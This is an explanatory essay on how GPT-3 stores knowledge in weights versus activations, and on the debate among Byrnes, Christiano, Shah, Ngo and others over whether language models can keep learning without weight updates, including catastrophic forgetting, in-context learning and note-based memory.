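# World models in GPT-3's weights, and whether a trained language model can learn

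## Weights, activations and the two places a language model can hold information

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the best known, and reported that it could answer trivia questions, translate and do three-digit arithmetic without being trained specifically for those tasks. Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that such a model's understanding of the world can grow without limit only through training. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. Byrnes doubted that anything like GPT-3 would become AGI unless information could pass from its running computation back into its stored numbers. Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano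 and Richard Ngo, who also work on AI safety, each disputed part of this.

A network's weights, which many papers call parameters, are its stored numbers. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The network's activations are the temporary numbers it computes while it processes a particular input. Most of the dispute is about how much a system can do with activations alone.

### One sentence through GPT-3

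GPT-3 has 175 billion weights in 96 layers. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, holds up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

Before GPT-3 processes the unfinished sentence "The kettle was cold because nobody had switched it", software splits it into about ten tokens. A table of weights holds a vector for each token, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers. The network adds another vector to mark the token's position, so that word order can make a difference.

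The vectors then go through the 96 layers in turn. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which yields a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results of the comparison into proportions that add up to one, and takes an average of the values in those proportions. In symbols:

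Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive proportions. At the position of "it", a large proportion might fall on "kettle", which would add numbers that encode something about kettles to the vector at "it". Each layer of GPT-3 runs 96 of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices and with keys of 128 numbers. A mask sets the proportions for later positions to zero, so information flows only from left to right.

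The feed-forward part treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce one with four times as many entries, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to bring it back to 12,288 entries. The attention and feed-forward parts both add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at "it" accumulates information through the layers. The dimensions imply that about 116 billion of GPT-3's weights are in the feed-forward parts and about 58 billion are in attention.

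After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the kettle sentence, "on" should get a high probability. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. One run from text to prediction is called a forward pass.

Because earlier positions never depend on later ones, their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software can therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them. The cache speeds up the model and, as *Prompt Cache* (2023) points out, does not affect its accuracy. It is the nearest thing a running transformer has to a memory of the conversation so far. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives a formula in which each token adds two vectors (a key and a value) per layer and attention head. With GPT-3's dimensions and two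 bytes per number, that comes to about 4.7 megabytes per token and 9.7 gigabytes for a full window, compared with 350 gigabytes for the weights. The cache figure is probably somewhat high, since GPT-3 restricts attention to nearby tokens in alternate layers.

For Llama-3-70B, a later model from Meta, Singh calculates 140 gigabytes of weights and a larger cache, 328 gigabytes at a million tokens. But a cache's size in bytes is a poor measure of the information it holds. GPT-3's full cache can be computed entirely from its weights and a text of perhaps 1,500 words, which takes up about ten kilobytes as a plain file.

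### One training step

Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are useless. Suppose the training text continues with "on", and the network gave "on" a probability of 2 per cent. The training procedure measures the error as a single number, the loss, which is higher when the network gave the actual next token a lower probability. The procedure, called gradient descent, then determines whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that helps. Because of the mask, one pass over a text produces a prediction at every position, so each token is both a target to predict and context for later tokens.

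Any single sentence in the training data had little effect on GPT-3's weights. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which is roughly 94,000 updates at full batch size. Each update combined the errors from millions of predictions. The training run covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the filtered web text OpenAI had collected.

A closed-book test gives some idea of what the weights hold after training. Brown and colleagues gave the finished model trivia questions from TriviaQA, and it got 64.3 per cent right. The context window held only an instruction and the question, with no documents or sample questions, so those answers had to come from the weights.

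Byrnes called the two processes the inner and outer algorithms, and his critics adopted the distinction. His example is a program that learns to play PacMan. The inner algorithm, also called the trained model, takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs moves. The outer algorithm is the learning procedure, probably gradient descent, which edits the inner algorithm so that it tends to play better. After training, a programmer can switch off the outer algorithm and the inner one will keep playing. In a comment under his essay, Byrnes wrote that in GPT-3 the outer algorithm edits weights and the inner algorithm edits activations.

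### What remains when a session ends

Engineers call the use of a trained model inference. Suppose a user pastes the first few pages of a new machine's manual into GPT-3's context window and asks about them. During the session, the activations depend on the manual, and the answers can be good. When the session ends, the software discards the activations, and the 175 billion weights are exactly the same as before. Anything from the session that survives is text, in a transcript or a file of notes.

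As a small exception, some services keep the key-value cache of an opening text that many requests share and load it again when the next request arrives. *Prompt Cache* describes this kind of reuse. It saves computation, but processing the same text again would produce the same numbers, and the model uses its weights in the same way afterwards.

A product can seem to remember its users even though the model's weights stay the same. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the AI publication Transformer, Anthropic's Claude product stores information from chats in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would a web link or an attached file. Praising a good answer during a chat doesn't change the weights either. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, and users then deal with the same frozen model for months,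 according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Departures from this are still experimental. In November 2026, The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* on a model with 27 billion weights that had edited some of them, but found no independent replication.

### Four things that go by the name of learning

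People who disagree about whether language models can learn often have different processes in mind. Four of them matter here.

| Process | What changes | Where the result sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All the weights, from a random start | Weights | Until someone trains the model further |
| Fine-tuning | The weights of an already trained model, or a small set added to them | Weights | Until someone trains the model further |
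| In-context learning | Activations only | Activations | As long as the material stays in the context window |
| Lookup | A store of text outside the network | Files or a database | Until someone deletes the text |

Fine-tuning updates the weights in the same way as the original training, but on much less data. Brown and colleagues say it usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a task. They wanted to see how well GPT-3 would perform without fine-tuning, so they did not fine-tune it. A variant that takes less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.

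Brown and colleagues tested in-context learning, which is improvement on a task because of material in the context window, with no change to the weights. They placed some 10 to 100 worked examples before each new question. This raised GPT-3's score from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent on TriviaQA and from 14.4 to 41.5 per cent on another set of questions, WebQuestions. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they mostly could not have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of WebQuestions was unfamiliar to GPT-3, in which case the examples mainly showed it what sort of answer to give. Other tests did involve something new, such as using an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. The paper does not settle whether GPT-3 learns tasks from scratch in this way or recognises patterns from its training.

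Lookup is what happens when a chatbot searches the web or consults notes from an earlier chat. Retrieval-augmented generation is a common form of it. The store of documents can be any size, but a document affects a prediction only after software copies some of it into the context window, where it acts through activations like any other text. The model must process that text again in each new session unless someone has kept the cache. Even with excellent retrieval, the system still depends on what its inner algorithm can do with a page it never encountered in training.

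### Why developers do not simply leave training on

If training puts knowledge into the weights, it seems natural to keep training the model while people use it. This goal is called continual learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time. "Incrementally" means that new knowledge adds to the old without overwriting it.

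When a network trains on one task and then another by ordinary gradient descent, the updates for the new task are calculated without regard to the old one and tend to push the weights away from the values that suited it. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage might be mild, since many small changes could mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that simple networks trained on one set of data forgot it drastically after even a little training on another. McCloskey and Cohen called the loss catastrophic because it was so much worse than human forgetting, and it is still known as catastrophic forgetting.

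Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the examples come mixed together, so lack of capacity doesn't cause the forgetting. The standard remedy is likewise to mix old data in with the new, but this takes more resources the more the network has to retain. They report that companies tend to retrain from scratch at intervals instead. Methods that protect old knowledge more directly often make the network worse at learning anything new. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts continual learning among the major unresolved problems of machine learning.

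### The question as Byrnes posed it

Byrnes expected any AGI to be able to take in raw material about an unfamiliar subject, form concepts for it, and build further concepts from those, "in an arbitrarily high tower". He called this the AGI-hard part of learning. A system might have this capability in either of two ways. The outer algorithm might keep editing the weights while the system works on a problem, in which case the two algorithms would have the capability together. Or the inner algorithm might have it alone. In that case, a trained model given a new textbook could run for an hour with its weights fixed, gain a great deal of knowledge, and build on it.

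GPT-3 fails the textbook test because a textbook does not fit into its 2,048-token context window. Transformer reports that several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens, and Byrnes said that the finite window was not his main point. He was asking whether, given enough space, an inner algorithm that changes only its activations can keep extending its knowledge without limit, or whether some of what it works out must eventually go into the weights.

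## The view that new knowledge must enter the weights

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, thinks that some new knowledge must enter the weights because activations are a poor place to build up new concepts. He developed this view in several texts between 2020 and 2026, giving different reasons at different times, some much stronger than others.

### The first version, in 2020

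Byrnes opened *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) by rating his confidence as very low and saying he had almost deleted the essay. In 2023 he added a note at the top warning readers not to assume he still agrees with even most of it. But he repeated its main worry in everything he wrote later on the subject.

The essay starts from a theory that people understand things using a huge collection of generative models in the brain, each of which predicts certain sensations or predicts that certain other models will be active. A person can combine the models for "purple" and "jar" into a purple jar because their predictions are compatible, but can't combine "stationary" and "dancing" because theirs contradict each other. On this theory, people understand a new scene by searching for the combination of models that fits it best. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3's layers had learned to approximate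 this search, and he believed strongly that GPT-3 had captured human-like concepts and could combine them much as people do.

Byrnes doubted that a GPT model could acquire a concept that people weren't already using. His example was quantum capacitance, an idea from physics. Someone who has never heard of it reads a couple of descriptions, finds a way to picture it, checks the picture against the physics she already knows, and can then use the concept and build on it. Byrnes was confident that a future GPT could learn the concept by gradient descent from a large number of texts that use it. He was sceptical that one good explanation in the training data would be enough, and more sceptical that the model could invent the concept.

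Byrnes had little doubt that a transformer can alter its activations quickly and flexibly in response to a thought-provoking text in its context window. But he thought this would take the model only a couple of steps beyond the concepts that people commonly used in its training data. On his account, a model can change in response to a single example, but that change is temporary and limited, and a lasting change takes many examples. He had no measurement to support "a couple of steps", and he acknowledged that the problem might not matter or that someone might find a way around it.

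### Synapses, working memory and the banana hat

In the discussion under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes applied the contrast to GPT-3. A world model is a system's internal representation of how things are and how they relate, which it uses to make predictions. Byrnes was "very impressed" that GPT-3's weights could store "an open-ended world model of greater and greater complexity" as training went on. But he was "not so optimistic that the GPT-3 activations can do that" unless information somehow passed from the activations to the weights.

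Byrnes compared this with the brain. Over a lifetime, people build their world model by editing synapses, the connections between neurons. They also use working memory to combine what they already know on the spot, which Byrnes holds involves no editing of synapses. Someone seeing a banana hat for the first time would know at once what it was, how to handle it and roughly what it weighed, because they already have concepts of bananas and hats. In this comparison, GPT-3's training corresponds to editing synapses, and its running computation corresponds to the quick combining, with a better working memory than a person has. Byrnes found the quick combining impressive, but thought it reached its limit when a subject has many new concepts that build on one another, as linear algebra does. He later built a thought experiment on that example.

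On Byrnes's account, the AGI-hard part of learning is hard because each new idea must become firm enough to serve as a foundation for the next one, and a temporary combination of old ideas is not firm enough. Shah suggested that an AI system could keep its new knowledge in an external memory instead. Byrnes answered with the example of someone who takes a job repairing bicycles. After a while she knows thousands of connected things, such as how a chain moves, how it feels when it clicks onto the gear, and how a loose chain looks to her and feels to the rider. Byrnes argued that working memory and pen and paper lack the structure that makes knowledge easy to search and use, so the more she put there, the more she would get bogged down and miss things. He conceded that their capacity isn't the problem.

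Byrnes pictured structured knowledge as many small routines, each of which activates only in certain situations. For example, a programmer might believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. This is not quite true, but it does little harm because one routine activates when shared code contains a file path and another when it calls a system library. A written list could contain the same exceptions, but the programmer would have to remember to consult it at the right moment. Byrnes thought GPT-3 was more or less limited to routines that people had used when they wrote its training texts. He doubted that any AI could do alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) without adding routines of its own, such as one that recognises an idea the researchers have already tried.

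Shah proposed that the crux was whether a reasonably efficient AGI could do without editing its own weights after training. Byrnes agreed but wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective", because he thought a system that can't add to a structured store of knowledge is limited in what it can do, however much computing power it has.

Pen and paper is a better comparison for a database than for a context window. Attention compares each position with the earlier ones at every layer, without a separate lookup step. A sentence in the context window could therefore act like one of Byrnes's routines, affecting the computation only when something relevant comes up. The bicycle example can't show whether this works for thousands of connected new facts, so that has to be tested by experiment.

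### Learning in the middle of a problem

Byrnes expected AGI to have what he called "intelligence via online learning". An online learning algorithm receives data one piece after another and learns from each, in use as well as in training. The mundane argument for it is that the techniques exist and would make a deployed system better over time, so engineers might as well use them. Byrnes made the stronger claim that an AGI would need to update its weights while working on a question in order to answer it. If someone asked a question at time 0 and got the answer at time 10, he expected the system to learn something between 0 and 5 that changed its weights, and its work between 5 and 10 to depend on that change.

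In his example from economics, a system expects demand curves to slope down, which suggests that a minimum wage should cost jobs, but then it encounters many studies that find no such effect. If this happens during training, the weight updates may produce a subtler understanding that reconciles the two, and later learning can build on it. A person who met the same conflict at work would resolve it the same way she learned as a student. GPT-3 would need a different process, because in use it can change only its activations. Byrnes compared a person without this constant editing to an amnesiac. Shah disagreed about GPT-3, because what it computes from the first worked examples in a prompt is already crucial to its answer.

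Byrnes's own description of the brain makes the contrast less sharp. In another comment he explained that the hippocampus, a small region with a limited and unstructured memory, can memorise something after one exposure. By replaying the experience repeatedly, it gradually moves the relevant information into the large, structured memory of the neocortex. So people also hold a new fact at first in a memory without the structure that Byrnes considers essential. The hippocampus does at least learn by changing synapses, and no engineer has to arrange the transfer to the neocortex. Still, the example doesn't settle how soon new knowledge has to reach permanent memory, and a delay of hours or days would be much easier to engineer than updates in the middle of a thought.

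### A wrong belief in the weights

A model that kept learning through activations alone would have a world model in two parts, with old knowledge in the weights and new knowledge in the activations. Byrnes called this "centaur-like" and found it strange. It is most awkward where the two parts disagree. If the model works out that something it learned in training is false, the weights still encode the false belief, and Byrnes asked whether the activations could somehow act as if they were overwriting those weights.

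Ngo disagreed with Byrnes on many points but shared this concern. He wrote that if an AGI learned English in training and French while in use, it would carry out two very similar skills in totally different ways. He also asked what happens when the system reads a correction to a fact it learned in training.

Suppose a model learned from thousands of documents that a certain bridge is open to lorries, and is then given a notice in its context window that the bridge has closed to them. The model can easily repeat the notice. But its weights may also encode delivery routes, journey times and advice to drivers that assume the bridge is open, and the activations have to counteract each of these whenever it comes up, in every session. If training had changed the belief itself, some of these consequences might have changed too, though this isn't guaranteed.

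The argument shows that such a system would be untidy, and Byrnes claimed only that it "just seems weird". Shah found such a split plausible and acceptable. Byrnes also suspected that activations can hold much less information than weights, but comparing their sizes in bytes can't show whether he was right.

### Two solutions to one problem

Byrnes's 2021 essay mainly argued against the idea that AGI will arise as human intelligence did, with gradient descent in the role of evolution and the trained model in the role of the brain. He split the possibilities into five cases. The one closest to GPT-3 is a model that gets a large stock of knowledge from training and can then extend it arbitrarily far with gradient descent switched off. He accepted that such a system could exist, for example as a snapshot of an adult brain run forward in time. He thought nobody would build AGI this way, for two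 reasons.

One is that the project would have to solve its hardest problem twice, in two unrelated ways. Byrnes regards the ability to keep building a better understanding of the world as the core problem of AGI. The outer algorithm would need this ability and would store the results in weights. The inner algorithm would need it too, but would work by some method that no human designed or understands, and would store the results in activations. He thought it likelier that programmers would get the outer algorithm to do this, have trouble with the inner one or realise that they didn't need it, and keep the outer algorithm running while people used the system. He added that if he was wrong and some later GPT did become an AGI, he would expect it to happen through the inner algorithm.

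How much this matters depends on how hard each solution is to build. If training on text produces a good inner learner as a by-product, the second solution takes no extra work. The route Byrnes expected programmers to prefer has been harder than it sounds, partly because of catastrophic forgetting.

His other reason is that he had a hard time seeing how training could reward learning in a model that is also supposed to start out knowing an enormous amount. Suppose the training task is to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. The inner algorithm can succeed by already knowing the biology or by learning it from the book during the task. Byrnes's imagined system should be good at both. But any such task is easier for a model that starts with a better understanding of the world, so the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from becoming a good learner. Knowledge alone is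 simple to reward by taking the textbook away, which Byrnes describes as the GPT-3 approach.

He argued that evolution avoided this conflict because the genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge. The genome contains less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so a newborn has to learn. He later added the correction that a synapse count does not measure stored information, but he thought his conclusion would hold under very conservative assumptions. Engineers could similarly restrict what an artificial network starts with, but it would then lack the broad knowledge that makes language models useful.

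The incentive argument is weaker for information the weights could not have contained. If a novel in the training data names an invented character on its first page, a model predicts the later pages better by using that name, whatever its weights already contain about the world. Text is full of such details, and GPT-3 did learn to use an invented word after one definition. But the argument still has force for whole subjects. A textbook's main ideas usually appear in many other documents, so training can put them in the weights and may seldom reward a model for working them out from the book. Byrnes said that there could be strategies he hadn't thought of, and that his case against this kind of model was probably the weakest link in that part of the essay.

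### Why imitating a learner might not be enough

Byrnes argued in 2026 against the idea that training a model on records of learning could get around the incentive problem. The idea is that a model trained on enough examples of someone getting better at something might learn the process of getting better.

Byrnes gave the example of a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error and changes its weights as it goes. In his example, researchers record the program as it learns Breakout from a random start over a million steps. They train a transformer to predict the program's moves, then freeze the transformer's weights. The original program can keep improving if left running. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than the program did in the recording, even if all ten million moves fitted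 into the context window.

An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the one the teacher was running, including its rule for changing weights, and would then improve as the teacher does. No real computer can carry out that search. Training a transformer searches only the functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and it settles on the one that best matches the recorded moves. To keep up with the teacher, the transformer would have to simulate in its activations a different neural network and millions of successive changes to that network's weights. Byrnes holds that the only practical way to find the result of millions of steps of large-scale learning is to carry them out. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm itself and actually changing weights.

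Byrnes thinks the same holds for people. A language model may be good at imitating a man called Joe, both as he is today and after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training data covers. But he argues that it can't imitate the process that changed Joe, or at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building up a field that the data lacks. He granted that future models might match whatever a group of brilliant people could do in one minute, because people learn very little in a minute. He had in mind changes like a 15-year-old becoming a world expert by 35, and he thinks no system of notes could substitute for them.

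Some researchers report that transformers trained on records of a teacher learning could then learn new tasks without any change to their weights. Byrnes suspects that the transformers learned a skill from the teacher rather than how to learn. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game boss, and then beats it in two, has learned how to beat that boss. He proposed a cleaner experiment in which the records stop well before the teacher reaches its best play. If the transformer kept improving past that point in the same game, as the teacher would have, that would be strong evidence against his view.

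Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates but denies that they can imitate millions. He doesn't estimate where the limit lies, so his argument is stronger for learning that takes years than for what someone learns in a week on a new job. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

In 2021 he suggested that something like amplification, in which developers train a model to produce at once what it could previously reach only through longer work, might move information from activations to weights. He was willing to believe that someone could turn GPT-3 into an AGI by adding this sort of update mechanism. In 2026 he still regarded changes to the weights as necessary, and said that training language models on their own output would count as genuine continual learning because it changes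 the weights. But he had become more pessimistic, and did not believe that language models working without people could come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights.

### Patel, Sutskever and the wider complaint

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, developed a similar worry while trying to use the models for work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten and called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", because the model doesn't improve with practice as a human editor does. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, he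 argued, however good the notes became.

Patel's experience is one user's account of the models of mid-2025, and it supports only part of Byrnes's case. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the new versions, it began to make good suggestions about four paragraphs in. It had picked up some of his taste through activations alone, but this was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, a programming tool that condenses long sessions into summaries, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. This is evidence that knowledge needs to be stored somewhere durable, but it doesn't show that activations can't hold it in the first place. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would probably handle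 Patel's own podcasting tasks.

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, and he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once someone solved continual learning. By December he put more weight on gradual progress. He wrote that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He therefore did not expect the first company with a working method to get far ahead of the others. He still thought the problem was just as important. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that if models soon learn on the job by themselves, the industry's effort to train skills into them in advance is pointless, and if they don't, AGI is not imminent.

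According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast with Patel about continual learning. In that interview, in November 2025, he told Patel that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. This complaint is somewhat different, because a model that generalises badly would learn less from each experience wherever it stored the result. Letting it edit its weights would not by itself fix the problem Sutskever described.

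Some people at the leading companies are more optimistic. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But many researchers agree that the problem is important. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), given at a conference on the subject, began by observing that researchers often call continual learning a major missing component of modern models.

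People may not all mean the same thing by continual learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) observes that the field largely frames it as a problem of managing context. Byrnes had complained about this earlier that year. He wrote that people worry a model will lose track of information, so they propose longer context windows and better notes, but he thinks the model lacks the ability to form new ways of understanding the world.

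## The view that fixed weights suffice, and the view that models will learn to edit them

Christiano, Shah and Ngo replied to Byrnes in the comments under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Christiano and Shah argued that a trained model can itself learn during use while its weights stay fixed. Ngo agreed with Byrnes that the weights would have to change during use, but he expected the procedure for changing them to come from training, whereas Byrnes expected people to write it.

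### What GPT-3 learns from an article

Byrnes had argued that people invented every learning algorithm in use, so people would probably also invent the one behind AGI. As an example of what a learning algorithm does, he described reading a book and then understanding the subject better. Christiano pointed out that GPT-3 already does this on a small scale. It can read a 1,000-word article and then use its contents to answer questions or write related text. Nobody programmed this ability, which emerged while gradient descent trained the model to predict text. So by Byrnes's own description, an automated search had already found a learning algorithm.

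Christiano suggested some ways Byrnes might resist this. Byrnes might use "learning algorithm" to mean one that people understand, but then it is no surprise that people designed them all. He might think an article is too short to count, but models were working competently over longer and longer texts, and Christiano thought Byrnes should address that trend. Or he might think the learning is poor. A 1,000-word article filled more than half of GPT-3's context window, and the longest windows reported for Transformers are about 1,000 times longer. The objection about length is therefore much weaker than in 2021, and the dispute now depends mostly on the quality of the learning.

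Byrnes granted that GPT-3 "sorta" learns things in its earlier layers and applies them in later ones, and added a note to his essay saying so. He still denied that this is the right type of learning to make an AGI unless something also fine-tunes the model as it goes.

Christiano conceded in turn that recent progress in meta-learning (training a system to be good at learning) had been weak, as had the evidence that models like GPT-3 learn competently on the inside. He therefore thought that producing an AGI entirely by training might take something like 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³, so his lower figure is some 30,000 times GPT-3's, and his higher figure is 100,000 times the lower one. Christiano called the change in his view modest because it concerned how much computation the approach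 would take, not whether it would work.

Byrnes and Christiano also disagreed about how fast such a learner would run. Byrnes's example was tree search, in which a program plays out imaginary moves in a game, returns to where it started and revises its estimates. If nobody had thought of tree search, a network would have to invent it and run it with operations poorly suited to it. Byrnes guessed that the result would be orders of magnitude slower than a program someone wrote for the purpose. Christiano expected the slowdown to be much less than a factor of ten for almost any algorithm people care about. Neither had measurements, and Byrnes agreed that the question could be investigated further.

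### Shah's external memory

Shah questioned whether AGI needs what Byrnes called the AGI-hard part of learning. People count as generally intelligent, but he didn't feel that they can build ideas on ideas in an arbitrarily high tower, especially without paper, with the possible exception of mathematicians. This is a good objection to the word "arbitrarily", but it doesn't refute a weaker version of Byrnes's claim. The bicycle mechanic in Byrnes's example doesn't build much theory, but she still has to learn thousands of connected things.

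Shah accepted that people can't learn linear algebra without editing synapses, but he thought an AI system could learn it by reading and writing its external memory. Alternatively, developers could use a recurrent network, which carries a set of activations called a hidden state from one step to the next. Shah thought a large enough hidden state could do the job that Byrnes assigns to synapses.

Byrnes answered both suggestions with the bicycle mechanic, but his point about structure works better against notes than against a hidden state. A hidden state takes part in every step of the computation, and how well the network organises it depends on training. Weights also start out random, with no useful structure. To rule out a well-organised hidden state, Byrnes needs his other arguments, especially that training puts little pressure on a knowledgeable model to become a good learner.

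A commenter under a 2026 essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, estimated that on current hardware, ten dollars per million tokens would pay for a hidden state of about 85 gigabytes. The main limit is how fast a chip can read the state from its memory for each new token. The commenter thought that the activations in a key-value cache, or a recurrent state, could in principle represent a skill such as playing chess. But no current method trains a model to build up deep new skills in either one. If this is right, neither storage nor price is the obstacle to Shah's suggestion.

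Shah and Byrnes also disagreed about which process counts as learning. Byrnes held that when someone learns from a book, a fixed procedure in the genome is still editing her synapses. Shah compared this to describing an AGI as a chip that changes values in its memory, which is true but at the wrong level of abstraction. He argued that once people have schools, courses and practice exercises, they have a qualitatively new kind of learning. He saw GPT-3's use of worked examples similarly, as a learning ability produced by a simpler learning process.

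### Days between updates

Shah thought a reasonably efficient AGI could do without editing its weights, the question he had proposed as the crux. He allowed that constant editing might be the most efficient approach, but he would be surprised if it were many orders of magnitude more efficient.

Byrnes's preference for "effective" over "efficient" changes what would count as evidence. If a model with fixed weights did original research, but a million times less efficiently than a model that edits its weights, the result would count against Shah's claim that such a system can be reasonably efficient. If the question is whether it can be effective, the same result would count against Byrnes.

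Shah expected developers to train a system, deploy it for perhaps several days or more, and then train it again. Ngo asked whether this was so different from autonomous editing of the weights. If an AGI learned French during one deployment, the next round of training would presumably move the French into the weights. It could do this through self-supervised learning, in which the text itself supplies the right answers, as in GPT-3's training. Ngo would call that autonomous editing. Since this kind of learning doesn't require a long wait for feedback, he asked why not edit the weights all the time, which would also free up short-term memory.

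Shah replied that he expected gradient descent, or something like it, to consolidate new knowledge into the weights, possibly without human input. He didn't mind if Ngo called this autonomous editing, and wasn't sure that the label affected anything else they disagreed about. He hoped that the weights would hold general reasoning abilities and that most facts would move into memory, though he thought the division would be untidy. He saw something similar in people. On one theory, sleep consolidates the day's experiences into synapses, which suggests that learning within a day depends less on changing synapses.

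The cycle makes Shah's position much easier to defend. Activations and external memory only have to hold what the system learns between two updates, so Byrnes's case of the 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35 no longer applies directly. But Byrnes also thought that an AGI would sometimes have to learn something halfway through a hard question in order to finish it, and an update several days later would come too late.

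Ngo's question about why developers would wait also has a practical answer. Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights every time users gave it feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. A pause between versions gives developers time to filter the data, mix in older material and test the result.

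### Notes instead of weight updates

*Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further than Shah did and argues that, for most practical purposes, nothing a model learns on a particular job has to enter the weights. It says that even a month's record of work is too little data for fine-tuning to teach a model new things reliably, and it proposes using text instead. When the model finishes a task, it writes short memories, such as a company's preference for messages in German, and longer documentation of what it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window permanently, and the model looks up the documentation when it needs to.

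Programmers already work this way with Claude and ChatGPT. The author thinks the results are mediocre because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know, so it must distinguish what it learned in training from what it learned during the task. It also has to recognise when an old note is irrelevant. When the author left a note about apples in the context window, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5, another language model, always brought it up. This is one person's experience, but it bears on Byrnes's idea that useful knowledge consists of routines that activate only in the right situations. Since Claude was able to ignore the irrelevant note, Kimi's failure to do so isn't inherent in using notes.

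The author suggests training models to do this better. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a new copy would use them on other tasks. The reward would depend on combined performance, with a penalty for long notes. The author guesses that about 89 per cent of the later tasks should resemble the first, 10 per cent should be unrelated and 1 per cent should repeat it exactly. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Gradient descent would put the skill of using notes into the weights, but not the notes' contents. The author calls the idea a sketch and has not tested it.

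The essay calculates how long such a system could run, assuming a context window of a million tokens with half reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, it can continue for 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. The author made up the figures to show how much room there is, and they are reasonable as an estimate of storage. But Byrnes had already conceded that capacity was not his objection. He would want to know whether, after 50 days, the model can use half a million tokens of notes as well as a mechanic uses what she knows.

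Another commenter cites a result that gives some support to the idea that text can be searchable enough. Researchers stored a long input in a Python environment and let the model search it with code and call itself on parts of it. The commenter reports that this greatly improved results on tasks with long inputs, even when the input would have fitted in the context window. For GPT-5, the median cost was about the same, but each run took several times longer. The experiment tested finding and combining information, so it doesn't show that a model can learn a difficult skill from notes.

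The commenter who had calculated the cost of a hidden state doubted this. The commenter argued that language models can learn the rules of chess from their context window, but can't learn to play as well as the best people from a similar amount of experience, and that larger models are not on course to either. A more relevant case is fluency in a new theory that a project develops as it goes. The essay's author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game to some extent after reading the rules and a few examples. If it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh copy with those notes would play better, and the process could be repeated. Neither reports an experiment showing how far this improvement would go. Byrnes would expect it to level off early, because the notes can only combine concepts the model already has.

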